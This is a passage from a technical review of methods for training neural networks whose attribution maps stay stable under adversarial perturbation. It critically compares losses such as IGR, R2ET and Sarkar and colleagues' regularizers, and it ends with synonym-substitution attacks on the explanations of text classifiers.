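Both versions matched or beat PGD training everywhere, though on CIFAR-10 they classified only 72% to 74% of clean images correctly, compared with 80% for PGD training and 90% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet they kept many more of the top pixels but hardly improved the overall ranking, as one would expect, because Pearson's correlation depends mostly on the largest scores. ART had a higher Kendall's tau on all three colour datasets, but two of the three results are Singh and colleagues' own figures.

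Ivankay and colleagues also varied the weight $\lambda$ on Fashion-MNIST from 0 to 1.5. Stability rose with $\lambda$ and levelled off above 1.

Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks using seven schemes for setting the random initial weights, then attacked their input-gradient maps. All the networks classified more than 98% of clean images correctly, but among the PGD-trained networks, top-k intersection ranged from 11% to 40% and Kendall's tau from 0.01 to 0.55. AAT narrowed these ranges to 30–39% and 0.18–0.28, though the highest tau with PGD training was almost twice the highest with AAT. Depending on the initial weights, a comparison of two single networks could have favoured either method, which is a reason to be cautious about every table in this literature.

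### The integrated gradients regularizer

Wang and Kong presented a similar loss at NeurIPS in 2022, the integrated gradients regularizer (IGR). It replaces Pearson's correlation with plain cosine similarity:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L_{adv}(\theta,x',y)+\lambda\big(1-\cos(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(x'))\big)\Big].$$

$L_{adv}$ is the loss from an existing method for defending predictions. Wang and Kong tried PGD adversarial training, TRADES, and MART, a variant of adversarial training that gives more weight to images for which the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

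They justify pairing the two terms by the fact that cosine similarity ignores length. If a map has no negative entries and the output at the baseline is zero, completeness gives

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x),$$

so a longer map guarantees a higher score for the correct class. In their picture, the adversarial loss makes the map of the perturbed image longer while the cosine term keeps its direction. A prediction depends on the gap between class scores, however, so a high score for the correct class isn't enough to protect it.

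In principle, the inner step should search for the $x'$ whose attribution map has the lowest cosine similarity to the clean image's map. Wang and Kong skip that search. For the cosine term, they reuse the perturbed image that adversarial training has already produced to compute $L_{adv}$. One training step with PGD then runs as follows.

1. Compute the IG map of the clean image.
2. Run the usual PGD search for a perturbed image $x'$.
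3. Compute the IG map of $x'$.
4. Add the adversarial loss at $x'$ to $\lambda$ times the cosine distance between the two maps, and update the weights.

The search in step 2 needs only first derivatives, so the vanishing second derivatives of ReLU networks can't stall it. But it follows the direction that most damages the prediction, which can be orthogonal to the one that changes the map most, so the penalty may often be applied to an image whose map has hardly changed. Wang and Kong's comparison doesn't include a network trained with the full search, so it doesn't show how much protection is lost by using the shortcut.

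Wang and Kong trained each defence with and without IGR and attacked the IG maps as in their tests of IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM.

| Dataset | Defence | Top-k, alone | Top-k, with IGR | Tau, alone | Tau, with IGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD | 34.35% | 33.40% | 0.1846 | 0.1582 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 36.37% | 56.13% | 0.2127 | 0.4537 |
| MNIST | MART | 32.50% | 37.34% | 0.1261 | 0.1854 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD | 32.00% | 53.36% | 0.1516 | 0.3750 |
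| Fashion-MNIST | TRADES | 57.01% | 80.62% | 0.2582 | 0.6565 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MART | 58.57% | 57.97% | 0.4262 | 0.4317 |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 72.21% | 73.37% | 0.5578 | 0.5775 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 78.28% | 80.26% | 0.6903 | 0.6940 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 76.11% | 76.56% | 0.6192 | 0.6328 |

Adding IGR improved stability in 15 of Wang and Kong's 18 comparisons, although they write that it improves both measures for every defence. It made maps less stable on both measures with PGD training on MNIST, and slightly lowered top-k intersection with MART on Fashion-MNIST. The largest gains were with TRADES on the two greyscale datasets, where top-k intersection rose by about 20 points or more, and with PGD on Fashion-MNIST, where the baseline was unusually weak. On CIFAR-10, no defence gained more than two points. This suggests that TRADES alone would give nearly all the available benefit for colour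 photographs.

Wang and Kong also retrained AdvAAT and ART, and combined TRADES with the Pearson loss instead of IGR.

| Dataset | Measure | AdvAAT | ART | TRADES + Pearson loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Top-100 intersection | 51.74% | 30.38% | 52.04% |
| MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.3791 | 0.1439 | 0.4315 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-100 intersection | 73.62% | 31.71% | 79.15% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.5810 | 0.2079 | 0.5794 |
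| CIFAR-10 | Top-1000 intersection | 72.11% | 70.44% | 71.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kendall's tau | 0.5484 | 0.6875 | 0.5239 |

These figures come from an independent test of AdvAAT under a much longer attack than its inventors used. AdvAAT clearly beat PGD training, IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM on the greyscale datasets. On CIFAR-10 it did no better than PGD training, although Ivankay and colleagues had reported a lead of 24 points in top-k intersection. In Wang and Kong's tests, ART also lost its 24-point lead over PGD training on CIFAR-10, though it kept a higher Kendall's tau. The networks, the value of $k$ and the attack length all differed from the original tests, so the original figures may still be correct, but they seem to depend heavily on the set-up.

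### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and Kong's main argument for cosine similarity is a theorem that links it to Kendall's tau. Let $Y$ be the clean map and $X$ and $X'$ two perturbed maps, all without negative scores. Suppose a chain of steps leads from $X$ to $X'$. Each step either swaps two scores or shrinks one score, and no step raises the cosine similarity with $Y$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X,Y)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\tau(X',Y)],$$

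where the expectation runs over random clean maps $Y$ that satisfy those conditions. On average, then, the perturbed map with the higher cosine similarity also has a Kendall's tau at least as high.

The proof is easiest to follow for a swap. Swapping the scores $x_p$ and $x_q$ doesn't change the length of $X$, so cosine similarity falls only if the dot product with $Y$ falls, which requires

$$(x_p-x_q)(y_p-y_q) > 0.$$

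This means the two features were in the same order in $X$ and $Y$. After the swap their orders differ, so one concordant pair becomes discordant. Pairs that include a third feature whose score lies between the other two can also change, but Wang and Kong show that on average those changes don't raise tau.

The theorem's assumptions do not fully match training. It concerns an average over random clean maps, whereas training uses one specific clean map per image. It also requires non-negative scores, which fits the usual practice of ranking features by absolute score, but the loss as written compares signed IG maps. If a perturbation reversed every sign, the cosine similarity would be −1 while the ranking by absolute score stayed the same. Finally, Wang and Kong assume that the chain exists. They found one at least 80% of the time in simulations with up to ten features, and they argue that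 the number of possible chains grows rapidly with the number of features, of which an image has thousands.

Even where the theorem holds, individual maps can go against it. Take a clean map with one dominant feature, and two perturbed versions of it:

| Map | Scores | Cosine similarity with clean map | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (10, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 1 |
| Small scores reversed | (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.999 | −0.2 |
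| Small scores multiplied by 10 | (10, 4, 3, 2, 1) | 0.90 | 1 |

Reversing the four small scores barely changes the map's angle, but it makes six of the ten pairs discordant. Multiplying those scores by 10 instead rotates the map by about 26° and leaves the ranking intact. A cosine loss would therefore penalize the harmless rescaling and almost ignore the reversal. Pearson's correlation behaves the same way here, with values of 0.999 for the reversal and 0.96 for the rescaling.

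Kendall's tau counts every pair of scores equally, and in a map with 1,024 scores, 81% of the pairs include none of the top 100. If a few pixels carry most of the importance, the order of the rest largely determines tau but hardly affects the cosine. Whether that is a fault in the loss or in the measure depends on the user. Someone who looks only at the brightest part of a map is unaffected when faint pixels change places, so some later losses protect only the top-ranked features.

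### Cosine similarity or Pearson's correlation

Wang and Kong correctly object that Pearson's correlation is unstable when the scores in a map are nearly equal, because a tiny change can then move it from one end of its range to the other. Kendall's tau has the same problem. If the scores (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) become (1.00, 1.01, 1.02), Pearson's correlation and tau both fall to −1, while cosine similarity stays at 0.9999. The fall to −1 reflects a real reversal of the ranking, which cosine similarity does not detect. Adding the same amount to every score in a map changes neither Pearson's correlation nor tau.

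The instability could still be a problem for optimization, since a loss that changes abruptly has very large gradients. When the positive and negative scores in each map nearly cancel, the mean is close to zero, and cosine similarity and correlation are almost equal.

Wang and Kong's experiment on networks trained with TRADES is the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two losses. Cosine similarity gave higher top-k intersection on all three datasets, by one to four points on the greyscale ones and by nine on CIFAR-10, where the Pearson loss left the maps less stable than TRADES alone. These results favour cosine similarity more clearly than the theory does. However, each figure is an average over repeated attacks, and Wang and Kong don't report how much it would vary between training runs. Ivankay and colleagues had found that this variation matters a great deal.

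### Which neurons are active

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive, and the input gradient depends on which units are active. Wang and Kong argue that IGR trains networks to activate the same units for the clean and the perturbed image. For a network with one hidden layer and random, normally distributed weights, and for images whose pixel values vary little, they derive

$$\cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(x')\big) \approx \frac{P(\text{active for both})}{\sqrt{P(\text{active for }x)\,P(\text{active for }x')}}.$$

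They call the right-hand side activation consistency. If half the units are active for each image and 45% of all units are active for both, the activation consistency is 0.9.

The formula makes the link plausible but can't describe the effect of training. With random weights of this kind, a unit is active for any given image with probability $\tfrac12$, and for both images with probability $\tfrac12-\tfrac{\theta}{2\pi}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the images. Activation consistency is then $1-\theta/\pi$, which depends only on the images. IGR can therefore affect consistency only by moving the weights away from the distribution assumed in the derivation.

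Activation consistency was higher with IGR than without it for every defence and dataset. The increase was largest with TRADES, where the maps also improved most. But more consistent activation doesn't always produce more stable maps. With PGD training on MNIST, consistency rose from 0.40 to 0.43 while both measures of map stability fell.

### Combining direction and distance

Joo and colleagues, whose scaling argument counts against Euclidean distance, nevertheless keep it in their own loss. A network could satisfy a pure cosine loss with gradients that point the same way throughout the budget but shrink towards its edge, and then reverse just beyond it. They expected this to make training unstable, so they penalize both kinds of difference:

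$$L(\theta,x,y) + \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\lambda_{\cos}\,\tfrac{1-\cos(\nabla S_y(x+\delta),\,\nabla S_y(x))}{2} + \lambda_2\,\|\nabla S_y(x+\delta)-\nabla S_y(x)\|_2\Big].$$

For each image, $\delta$ is a single random draw in which every pixel changes by up to $\epsilon$, so there is no inner search. To save further time, training treats the gradient at the clean image as a constant and adjusts only the gradient at $x+\delta$. Joo and colleagues report that this made training about 25% faster without a significant effect on accuracy or stability. On a ResNet-18, the whole method took four to five times as long as ordinary training, compared with 26 times for ART.

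Without a search, the loss needs only the mixed second derivatives of the outer step, so it would also work with ReLU. But in the experiments, softplus with $\beta=3$ permanently replaced ReLU in every network, so the maps come from the same smooth network that the loss trains.

Joo and colleagues measured stability differently from earlier researchers, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. "Noise similarity" is the cosine similarity between the maps of an image and a copy whose pixel values have been randomly changed by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale. The insertion score is the average probability of the correct class as the image's pixels are restored to a black image in the order given by the map. For the last column, the order comes from the map of an attacked image. The attack is the targeted one. It uses a picture frame as its target map, 100 iterations, and a budget of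 4/255 for the small network and 2/255 for the ResNet-18. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The results are for input-gradient maps.

| Dataset and network | Added loss | Noise similarity | Insertion | Insertion after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | None | 0.760 | 35.5 | 29.1 |
| | ART | 0.837 | 37.9 | 34.0 |
| | Euclidean | 0.881 | 41.1 | 33.4 |
| | Euclidean + cosine | 0.895 | 43.3 | 35.8 |
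| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | None | 0.724 | 40.8 | 31.7 |
| | Euclidean | 0.908 | 49.3 | 43.3 |
| | Euclidean + cosine | 0.931 | 53.4 | 48.9 |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | None | 0.790 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| | Euclidean | 0.913 | 44.2 | 35.4 |
| | Euclidean + cosine | 0.942 | 45.2 | 37.0 |

The combined loss has the best score in every column, but it lowers natural accuracy by about one percentage point. Both the combined loss and the Euclidean term alone beat a curvature penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues published in 2022.

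The Euclidean penalty alone accounts for 81% to 90% of the gain in noise similarity and 64% to 78% of the gain in insertion after an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the scaling argument. If networks lowered the penalty mainly by shrinking their gradients, it should do little for a measure that ignores length. The classification loss seems to prevent most of the shrinking. The cosine term helps, particularly on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, but most of the improvement comes from the Euclidean penalty.

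The combined method's lead in noise similarity is also weak evidence, since Joo and colleagues chose the weights of its two terms to maximize that measure, and the Euclidean loss is the special case $\lambda_{\cos}=0$. The scores after an attack don't have this problem, but they depend on both how good the map was at the start and how much the attack damaged it. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the attack lowered the ordinary network's score by 9.1 points and the combined method's by 4.5, a clear gain in stability. On ImageNet-100 the drops were 10.0 and 8.2. On the small network they were 6.4 and 7.5, so the combined method produced better maps there but didn't make them harder to attack. ART lost only 3.9 points, which suggests that its slow inner search gives some protection against an attacker that random perturbations don't.

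Ivankay and colleagues verified stable attributions on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10 in 2020, using Restricted ImageNet. Joo and colleagues later described their own work as the first to do so, though their method does require less compute.

When the cosine term had too large a weight, the maps highlighted the edges in every picture, whatever it showed. Such maps hardly change under noise, so noise similarity was very high, but the insertion scores were low. Tuning such a loss by stability alone could therefore lead to choosing a network of this kind.

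## Losses that protect the ranking of the most important features

People who read an attribution map usually look only at its few highest-scored features. A loan officer might see the three facts that counted most in a credit decision, and a doctor the brightest patch of a scan. For them it matters only that these features stay on top. Chao Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, point out a mismatch here: researchers test their networks with top-k intersection but train them with norms that count every feature equally. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who proposed IG-NORM.)

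### Why training can't use the ranking itself

For two maps $I$ and $I'$ with $n$ features and no ties, Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}\big[(I_i-I_j)(I'_i-I'_j)\big].$$

Kendall's tau depends only on the signs of the differences between feature scores. Suppose three features score 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. If a perturbation raises the second score to 0.49, tau stays at 1, but if it raises the score to 0.51, tau drops to 0.33 because one of the three pairs becomes discordant. The derivative is zero between such jumps, so gradient descent cannot optimize tau directly. Top-k intersection has the same problem.

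One substitute replaces each sign with a sigmoid of the score difference times a steepness $\beta$. With $\beta=100$, the gradient is about 0.66 for a pair 0.05 apart but practically zero for a pair 0.45 apart, even if that pair is in the wrong order and most needs correcting. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chao Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the 2022 paper, rejects the sigmoid because of these vanishing gradients. It also rejects surrogate losses designed by other researchers for top-k classification, because their bounds assume differences of at most one and gradient scores have no upper limit. Cosine similarity is smooth and on average moves with tau, but it depends on the whole map. The remaining option is to drop the sign function and train on the gap, which is the difference between two scores.

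### Three features and a margin

In the example, the gap between the first two features' scores is 0.05. Any perturbation that reduces this gap by more than 0.05 swaps their ranks, for instance by lowering the first score and raising the second by 0.03 each. The simplest margin loss is the hinge, $\max(0,\,m-\text{gap})$, which is positive whenever a gap is smaller than a chosen margin $m$. The loss in the table uses $m=0.10$ and protects only the top feature, so it is the sum of the hinge losses for that feature against each of the others.

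| Map | Scores | Top feature | Euclidean distance from clean map | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | First | 0 | 0.05 |
| First two swapped | (0.47, 0.48, 0.05) | Second | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| First two further apart | (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | First | 0.28 | 0 |

A norm loss penalizes the harmless widening of the gap between the features' attributions almost seven times as heavily as the swap in their ranking, and a cosine loss also penalizes the widening more. The hinge loss rises for the swap and falls to zero when the gap widens.

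The first row matters most for training. A norm loss is zero on the clean map because nothing has changed yet, but the hinge loss is already 0.05 because the gap between the top two features is too narrow to be safe. Training can therefore widen that gap without first finding an attack. The choice of $k$ also matters. For a user who sees the top two features as a set, the swap is irrelevant, and the gap to protect is the 0.40 between the second and third features.

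### Weighting each change by the pixel's importance

An earlier method keeps the inner attack and changes what the outer step penalizes. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian presented it at the AAAI conference in 2021, in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*. Let $A$ be the clean image's IG map for the correct class, with a black baseline, and $\Delta A$ the change in that map after the perturbation. Their weighted attribution change regularizer is

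$$L_{W} = \sum_{i\in P_1}|\Delta A_i| + \sum_{i\in P_2}|A_i\,\Delta A_i|.$$

$P_1$ contains the pixels whose change in score has the opposite sign to their original score, and $P_2$ contains those where the signs match. A positive score that falls therefore adds the full amount of the fall to the loss. A positive score that rises adds the rise multiplied by the original score, on the reasoning that the change reinforces a correct attribution.

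In the three-feature example, the swap adds a penalty of 0.03 for the first feature and 0.45 × 0.03 for the second, a total of about 0.04. Moving the first two apart adds 0.30. The penalty takes account of a feature's importance but not of how close its score is to the nearest other score, so it has the same problem here as a plain norm. It also gives little weight to sharp rises in the scores of unimportant pixels. If the third score rose from 0.05 to 0.55 and became the largest, that rise would add only 0.025. Completeness limits this problem because, if the network's output stays the same, other scores must fall by the same total, and a fall in a positive score is penalized in full.

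The other regularizer is contrastive. Sarkar and colleagues reason that an object usually covers a small part of a picture, so the correct class's map should concentrate on a few pixels and the map of the strongest wrong class should not concentrate anywhere. They apply a softmax to each map of the perturbed image, which turns its scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and compare the results $P_{true}$ and $P_{wrong}$ with the uniform distribution $U$:

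$$L_{C} = \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{wrong}) - \mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_{true}).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Minimizing $L_C$ flattens the map for the wrong class and sharpens the map for the correct class.

As written, this term should have very little effect. The method attributes class probabilities, so by completeness a map's scores sum to at most 1. If a total of 1 were split equally among 50 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, the divergence from uniform would be about 0.00001, far too small to matter next to the classification loss. The divergence becomes large only if large positive and negative scores cancel, or if the code rescales the maps first.

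The sharp, sparse maps of adversarially trained networks can still change noticeably under perturbations that preserve the prediction. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adding a block that smooths the network's internal feature maps made the saliency maps more stable while largely preserving their sparsity.

The full objective adds both regularizers, each with a weight of 1, to the classification loss on the perturbed image. The inner step is the same as in IG-SUM-NORM with $\beta=1$ and leaves out the contrastive term to save computation. It therefore searches for large changes of any kind, and only the outer step distinguishes important pixels from unimportant ones.

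Sarkar and colleagues also argue that their objective is an upper bound on that of PGD adversarial training. The proof requires $L_C$ never to be negative. But $L_C$ is negative when the wrong class's map is uniform and the correct class's is not, which is what the regularizer aims for, so the proof fails when training succeeds.

### What each regularizer contributes

Sarkar and colleagues used the same four datasets and small networks as the IG-NORM experiments. In the table, "unweighted" means that both regularizers use $|\Delta A_i|$ instead of $|A_i\,\Delta A_i|$, so that a change in attribution counts the same at every pixel.

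| Dataset | Measure | IG-SUM-NORM | Contrastive only | Weighted change only | Both | Both, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Top-1000 intersection | 66.33% | 67.95% | 68.41% | 69.50% | 68.71% |
| Flower | Kendall's tau | 0.7974 | 0.8012 | 0.8065 | 0.8121 | 0.8089 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Top-100 intersection | 72.08% | 78.77% | 79.11% | 81.50% | 79.89% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.6747 | 0.6974 | 0.7000 | 0.7216 | 0.7023 |
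| MNIST | Top-100 intersection | 72.45% | 76.62% | 77.88% | 81.00% | 79.00% |
| MNIST | Kendall's tau | 0.3111 | 0.3203 | 0.3217 | 0.3494 | 0.3315 |
| GTSRB | Top-100 intersection | 74.04% | – | – | 77.15% | – |
| GTSRB | Kendall's tau | 0.7684 | – | – | 0.7889 | – |

The combination beats IG-SUM-NORM everywhere, by 3 to 9 points in top-k intersection, but the two regularizers may not be the cause. They penalize quite different things, yet either one alone achieves between half and three quarters of the gain, and their scores are within 1.3 points of each other. A shared cause, such as some detail of the training set-up, would explain this. A network trained with the same search and neither regularizer would show whether the regularizers are responsible, but the ablation doesn't include one.

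The last column shows the effect of removing the weights that give important pixels more protection. The score falls by 0.8 points on Flower, 1.6 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.0 on MNIST. Sarkar and colleagues call this a substantial reduction, but results vary enough between training runs that differences of this size could be due to chance.

The comparison with IG-SUM-NORM may also mix averages with medians. The IG-SUM-NORM figures match those in the original 2019 paper to the last digit, so they appear to be copied from it, and they are averages over the test images. Sarkar and colleagues describe their own figures as medians. If both descriptions are right, part of the gain could come from the different statistic.

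With the larger network that Singh and colleagues used, the method kept 95.50% of the top 1,000 pixels on Flower, compared with 79.84% for ART. On GTSRB the lead was only 0.2 points, although Kendall's tau rose from 0.89 to 0.95. Ten people also compared maps from this method, PGD training and IG-SUM-NORM, and chose the one truest to the object. They chose this method's map 70% of the time on Flower and 50% on GTSRB, but on Fashion-MNIST it tied with IG-SUM-NORM at 40%.

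### The gap as a safety margin

*Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chao Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) works directly with the gaps in importance between features. Its method, R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness), trains on the input gradient of the predicted class's probability. Let $h_{ij}(x)=I_i(x)-I_j(x)$ be the gap between a feature $i$ in the top $k$ and a feature $j$ outside it. To change the top $k$, an attacker must make at least one of these gaps negative. An MNIST image with $k=50$ has 36,700 such pairs, about 12% of those that Kendall's tau would count.

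"Thickness" is the average gap along the straight line from the image to a perturbed copy, averaged again over many perturbed copies. Computing it directly would take a separate gradient for every point on every line. The derivation of a cheaper substitute starts with a first-order approximation. After a fraction $t$ of the perturbation $\delta$, the gap is roughly

$$h_{ij}(x+t\delta) \approx h_{ij}(x) + t\,\delta^\top\big(H_i(x)-H_j(x)\big),$$

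where $H_i$ is the derivative of feature $i$'s score with respect to the input. Averaging over $t$ from 0 to 1 turns $t$ into ½. The worst perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ points directly against $H_i-H_j$, so the average gap is at least about

$$h_{ij}(x) - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i(x)-H_j(x)\|.$$

Both terms depend only on the clean image. To raise this value, training can widen the gap or reduce the curvature, and since $\|H_i-H_j\|$ is at most $\sqrt2$ times the norm of the full matrix $H$, one curvature penalty serves for all the pairs. The R2ET loss is therefore

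$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) - \lambda_1\sum_{i\le k}\sum_{j>k}h_{ij}(x) + \lambda_2\|H(x)\|\Big].$$

With $\lambda_1=0$, only the curvature penalty remains. The double sum takes little compute, because it equals $(n-k)$ times the total of the top $k$ scores minus $k$ times the total of the rest. R2ET estimates the curvature by comparing the gradients at the image and at one nearby point. The whole loss adds two backward passes through the network, because no step runs an iterative search for an attack. R2ET takes the top $k$ features from the previous training iteration, so it needs no outside reference map.

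### Where the surrogate departs from the goal

The average gap can be positive even when the attack succeeds, because the attacker only has to make the gap negative at the end of the line. In the running example, with a gap of 0.05 and $\epsilon\|H_1-H_2\|=0.08$, the approximate bound on the average is 0.01, but the gap at the end can be as low as −0.03.

The sum of gaps also lacks the hinge's cut-off, so widening an already wide gap increases the sum as much as widening a narrow one by the same amount. With $k=1$, the clean scores (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) have gaps of 0.05 and 0.45, which sum to 0.50. If training changed the scores to (0.60, 0.62, 0), the sum would rise to 0.58 even though the first feature would no longer rank first. A variant called R2ET-mm reduces this problem by comparing only a limited number of pairs near the boundary between the top $k$ and the rest.

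Chao Chen and colleagues also derive a safe radius. No perturbation can reverse a pair if its length is at most

$$\frac{h_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|}.$$

If the gap is 0.05 and the denominator never exceeds 0.5, the radius is 0.1, and doubling the gap doubles the radius. Multiplying every score by ten changes the loss that R2ET trains on but not this ratio. However, training on the ratio was unstable and had difficulty converging.

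The R2ET paper presents the result as a guarantee against all attacks, but R2ET doesn't provide one. It reduces curvature at the clean image, whereas the formula requires the maximum curvature over the whole neighbourhood. The proof also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, but R2ET's networks use ReLU, so their gradients change abruptly where a unit switches on or off. In the image and brain-network experiments, almost every attack reversed the order of at least one pair of features in its first iteration. R2ET can keep most of the top features in place, but it doesn't preserve the whole ranking.

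### Results on tables, images and brain networks

The 2024 experiments use eight datasets, including three tables of personal records (Adult, Bank and COMPAS) with 16 to 28 features. On MNIST, the network predicts whether two handwritten digits are the same. ROCT consists of retinal scans, and its ranked features are 512 neurons near the network's output rather than pixels. ADHD and BP contain graphs of brain connections.

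The main attack targets the ranking by minimizing the same sum of gaps that R2ET maximizes. It is much stronger than an attack on the Euclidean distance between maps. On the ADHD dataset, the ordinary network kept 81.1% of its top features under the distance attack but only 45.5% under the ranking attack. Testing with only the distance attack would therefore have made an undefended network look fairly stable.

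The table shows top-k intersection after the ranking attack, with $k=8$ for the first three datasets and 50 for the others.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Softplus | Curvature penalty only | Gaps only | R2ET | R2ET-mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 87.6% | 97.4% | 87.1% | 97.5% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| Bank | 83.0% | 95.4% | 78.4% | 100.0% | 80.4% | 75.1% |
| COMPAS | 84.2% | 99.5% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 82.1% |
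| MNIST | 59.0% | 62.9% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 85.7% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5% | 67.2% | 77.1% | 67.3% | 75.0% | 78.0% |
| ROCT | 71.9% | 73.9% | 78.9% | 79.4% | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| ADHD | 45.5% | 42.5% | 58.2% | 60.7% | 71.6% | 58.8% |
| BP | 69.4% | 68.7% | 75.0% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 73.8% |

Chao Chen and colleagues conclude that R2ET and its variants perform best on most datasets. This holds when the best variant is chosen separately for each dataset, but the full R2ET loss beats every baseline on only three of the eight: MNIST, ROCT and ADHD.

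On all three tabular datasets, the gap term alone raised top-k intersection by 7 to 17 points over ordinary training, while the curvature penalty alone lowered it. The 2023 workshop paper suggests that a network can keep a few features apart by widening the gaps between them, but that lowering the curvature also shrinks those gaps. But replacing ReLU with softplus did nearly as well on Adult and best of all on COMPAS. These percentages would also be high by chance, since two random sets of 8 of COMPAS's 16 features would share half their members on average.

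On the three image datasets, the curvature penalty accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The best variant with a gap term improves on it by less than one percentage point on each dataset, so the evidence that protecting the top features helps on images is weak. ADHD is the exception among the larger inputs, with R2ET leading by 13 points. However, R2ET's predictions there were worse, with an AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.76 for the curvature penalty alone. AUC is the chance that a network scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

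Chao Chen and colleagues also tested whether thickness predicts how many iterations an attack needs. On COMPAS the correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.06 for the norm of $H$. But they measured thickness on the path to an adversarial example, so the measure already contains information about how well an attack works. When they used random noise instead, the correlation for average thickness was 0.31 on COMPAS and 0.11 on BP.

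The gap term can also make an existing model's attributions more stable. Ordinary networks trained for at most ten more epochs (passes through the training data) with the gap term alone kept 100% of their top eight features on Adult and Bank and 97.8% on COMPAS.

No one yet knows what R2ET gives up by avoiding the inner attack. It was compared with only one baseline that used such an attack, and that baseline took a single attack step to keep training times similar. The resulting network was less stable than the ordinary one on four of the eight datasets. Chao Chen and colleagues did not compare R2ET with ART or with the method of Sarkar and colleagues. Chen and colleagues had argued in 2024 that adversarial training risks an arms race, in which attackers respond to each defence with stronger attacks. Chen has since returned to adversarial training in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training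 for Robust and Interpretable Models*.

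## Stable attributions for text classifiers

The losses described so far rely on inputs that can change by arbitrarily small amounts, as pixels can. In text, an attacker can only replace one word with another, such as "film" with "movie", with no intermediate steps.

A text classifier first looks up an embedding for each word, a list of several hundred numbers, and every later step is differentiable. The input gradient and IG assign a score to each of these numbers, and researchers add up the scores to get one per word. With IG, a positive score means that the word counts towards the predicted class, and a negative score means that it counts against it.

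### The attack and its budget

For text, the perturbation budget is the share of words that an attack may replace. With a budget of 15%, an attack can replace up to 15 words in a 100-word text. The budget doesn't limit how much each replacement changes the meaning, so an attack also needs rules about which replacements are acceptable. If the replacements change the text's meaning, a different attribution map may be correct.

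*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) describes TextExplanationFooler (TEF), an attack for text developed by the group that proposed the correlation loss for images.

1. Set the embedding of each word to zero in turn, and rank the words by how much this changes the map.
2. Take the highest-ranked word, skipping common function words, and look up 15 synonyms. Discard those that belong to a different part of speech.
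3. Try each remaining synonym. Keep the one that lowers the Pearson correlation with the original map most, provided that the predicted class stays the same.
4. Move on to the next word, and stop when the budget runs out.

TEF uses only the classifier's outputs and attribution maps, so vanishing second derivatives can't stall it. But its search is greedy, and may try as few as 225 of the roughly $4\times10^{17}$ combinations possible with 15 candidate replacements for each of 15 words. So a map that withstands TEF may still be vulnerable to a better search.

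Ivankay and colleagues attacked input-gradient maps, IG maps and attention weights, which set how much each word contributes when a network combines its word representations. They trained six kinds of classifier, from a small convolutional network to the transformers BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, on five datasets of news articles and reviews. Their attack, TEF, changed the maps far more than random synonyms did. No architecture resisted it significantly better than the others on gradient or IG maps, though the attention weights of transformers seemed more stable. Choosing the best synonym mattered more than the order in which words were replaced, since a random order weakened the attack only slightly.

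Some of TEF's word replacements are poor. In one news item, its changes included replacing "rumsfeld" with "clinton", and the correlation between the two maps fell to −0.07. The most common replacements on two of the film-review datasets include "cinematographic" for "movie". *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) describes TextFooler, an older attack on predictions. Human readers judged TextFooler's altered texts to be grammatical and similar in meaning to the originals, but Ivankay and colleagues measured similarity and fluency automatically for TEF.

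### Measuring map change against text change

A second attack draws its candidates from a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from its context. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, call it TransformerExplanationAttack (TEA). They also replaced the usual measure of stability, the change in the map alone, with a ratio:

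$$k(s) = \max_{\tilde s}\; \frac{d\big(A(\tilde s),\,A(s)\big)}{d_s(\tilde s,\,s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the original text, $\tilde s$ is an altered text with the same predicted class, and $A$ is the attribution map. The numerator is $(1 - r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two maps. The denominator measures how different the texts are, in one version by comparing their sentence-encoder embeddings. A high $k$ means a small change in the text caused a large change in the map.

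The shortest example in the paper is a four-word sentence that a classifier labels as negative with 99% confidence. After either attack, the classifier's confidence is still 95%.
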